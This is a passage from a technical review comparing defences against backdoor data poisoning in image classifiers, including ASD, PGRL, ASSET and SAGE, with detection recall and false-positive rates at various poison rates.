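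At a poison rate of 0.3%, HARVEY's large starting sample could be an advantage. In Guo and colleagues' tests, patch poisons at this rate still tended to have a lower loss than clean images, so the lower-loss half may have contained most of them. But even if it contained all 150, only 0.6% of the suspects would be poisons, and the reference model would have to learn the trigger from almost entirely clean data. If the poisons tend to have a higher loss than clean images, as they did under AdapBlend, the first split would more often put them in the clean half, and the reference model would start by unlearning those it had already fitted. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test either case.

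### Separating poisons from hard clean images

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* treats a low loss as a sign that an image is clean, not poisoned. Its method, ASD, adds low-loss images to a clean pool and ignores the labels of all the others. If the clean pool contains few poisoned images, the network has little chance to learn the trigger, so a poisoned frog image labelled "airplane" has a high loss, while an ordinary frog image has a low one.

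Some clean images also have a high loss because they are hard to recognise. When these were left out of the clean pool, the final model's clean accuracy was only about 80%. To find them, ASD makes a temporary copy of the network and trains it for one epoch on the whole training set with all the labels. In a test with BadNets, the loss on the poisons fell almost to zero, while the loss on hard clean images fell much less. ASD adds the images whose loss fell least to the clean pool and discards the copy. The method still depends on networks learning triggers quickly, but it measures that speed starting from a nearly clean network.

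ASD's high FPR comes mainly from the size of its clean pool. The pool holds half of the training set, so ASD treats the other half as suspect no matter how well it ranks the images. At a poison rate of 5%, a perfect ranking would put all 2,500 poisons and 22,500 clean images in the suspect half, giving an FPR of 47.4%. Chen and colleagues measured 47.7% on average, with a recall of 94.7%. As the poison rate approaches zero, the FPR of even a perfect ranking approaches 50%.

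At a poison rate of 0.3%, Guo and colleagues measured a recall of 12% for the patch attack, 62% for Freq and 33% for AdapBlend, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. In the patch test, about 132 of the 150 poisoned samples were in the clean pool, where they kept their false labels, so the pool's poison rate was about 0.53%, up from 0.3% in the original data.

This has two likely causes. First, one epoch with only 150 poisons may be too little for the temporary copy to learn the trigger, so the loss on the poisons falls slowly and ASD misclassifies them as hard clean images. Second, once enough poisons have joined the clean pool, the main network starts to learn the trigger, their loss falls, and ASD classifies them as clean because their loss is low. Guo and colleagues enlarged the pool more slowly at the start than the original method does, which should have helped, since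 the ASD paper reports that a pool that grows too quickly can let in many poisons.

### Comparisons with verified clean images

Trusted images alone are evidently not enough to handle rare poisons, because ASD had 100 such images. PGRL, Guo and colleagues' defence, also has 100 trusted images but uses them differently. It first trains only on these images for five epochs and averages their features to get a prototype for each class. It then trains only on images whose given label matches the class suggested by comparing their features with the prototypes.

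As a second check, PGRL can give a negative weight to images whose features are far from those of the trusted images with the same label. The network unlearns such an image only until it no longer predicts the image's given label. Neither check requires poisoned images to have an unusually low loss.

The next table gives recall and FPR from the comparison by Guo and colleagues. It includes D-ST, which they call EBD, as an example of a method that uses no trusted images and doesn't rank by loss. D-ST flags images whose features change most under augmentation.

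| Attack | Poison rate | PIPD | ASD | D-ST | PGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 95% / 0% | 100% / 47% | 100% / 8% | 99% / 2% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 0% / 2% | 12% / 50% | 100% / 7% | 100% / 3% |
| Freq | 5% | 91% / 0% | 91% / 49% | 30% / 18% | 93% / 3% |
| Freq | 0.3% | 0% / 2% | 62% / 49% | 91% / 80% | 93% / 3% |
| AdapBlend | 5% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 51% | 29% / 27% | 96% / 3% |
| AdapBlend | 0.3% | 0% / 0% | 33% / 50% | 21% / 19% | 86% / 2% |

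PGRL was the only one of the four with high recall and a low FPR in every row. Its final models had an ASR below 2% and clean accuracy above 91%. At a poison rate of 0.3%, an FPR of 3% means wrongly flagging about 1,500 clean images when there are only 150 poisons, so precision was only about 9% for the patch attack. D-ST also found all the patch poisons at both rates, which shows that a defence can find rare poisons without trusted images if it uses a property of that particular trigger. D-ST did much worse against the other attacks.

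PGRL needs both of its checks. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, label matching alone found 5% of patch poisons and 95% of AdapBlend poisons, while the feature weights alone found 99% of patch poisons and 7% of AdapBlend poisons. For label matching, PGRL also pushes the suggested labels towards equal class sizes to keep the network from assigning nearly every image to one class early in training. Without this adjustment, the ASR was 99% and clean accuracy fell to 16%. Guo and colleagues suggest using the observed label counts when classes are very unequal, but poisons distort those counts when the target class is rare.

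*ASSET*, Pan and colleagues' method, uses 1,000 trusted clean images without labels. One training step pushes the network towards equal scores for all classes on these images, and the next raises the loss on the training images. The two steps largely cancel out on clean training images, which resemble the trusted ones. Nothing offsets the second step on poisons, so their loss ends up high.

*ASSET* first selects likely poisons within each batch, because clean images would dominate the second step if there were few poisons. A small additional network learns to distinguish the batch from trusted images, and *ASSET* treats the images it distinguishes most confidently as suspects. This network uses the outputs of a model that has already trained on the poisoned data, so the trigger doesn't have to be easy to learn in the first few epochs. Finally, *ASSET* fits a normal distribution to the lower-loss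 half of the training set and flags images whose loss is too high for that distribution, so the defender doesn't have to choose an isolation rate.

At a poison rate of 0.05%, *ASSET* found all 25 BadNets poisons and 21 of the 25 Blend poisons, compared with 18 and 6 for ABL. At rates from 1% to 50%, it missed at most 17 poisons from either attack. In the Narcissus test, it found 23 poisons and also flagged about 170 clean images (an FPR of 0.34%). But when class sizes were very unequal, neither *ASSET* nor ABL found any BadNets poisons.

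### When the trusted images are wrong

Defenders may struggle to obtain images that are certainly clean. ASD still worked with up to three poisons among its 100 trusted images, but with four, the attack success rate was 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for CL. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which five defences that rely on trusted images failed even when less than 1% of those images were poisoned. In the same work, professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with altered features and correct labels.

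*SAGE* uses any poisons that an inspection finds. On CIFAR-10, it needs 20 verified clean images and two verified poisons, and it flags a training image if its features are closer overall to the poisons than to the clean images. The features come from a separate network trained on different photographs, so the attack cannot affect them through training. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors at a poison rate of 1%. *SAGE* reduced the ASR of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but the other three still had ASRs between 27% and 46%. Clean accuracy stayed above 92%. The comparison does not include ABL or any other method that isolates images by low early loss, so it does not measure how much using two verified poisons would improve on a loss ranking.

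*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) gives more direct evidence for using features from outside the poisoned data. It studies an attack that changes 3% of the labels and leaves all the training images untouched. A check that compares each image's label with those of similar images had an AUC of 0.546 with features from the poisoned model and 0.967 with features from a public model not trained on the labels. PIPD takes its features from a network trained on the poisoned data, so it may have a similar weakness, although the training images in this attack contain no trigger for its channels to detect.

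Better detection scores did not always lead to safer models either. For one pair of classes, Dey and Islam found that a rival method ranked the false labels better than their own method did, but attack success after retraining was 2.6 times as high with the rival method. The particular poisoned samples a defence misses can therefore matter as much as the number it misses.
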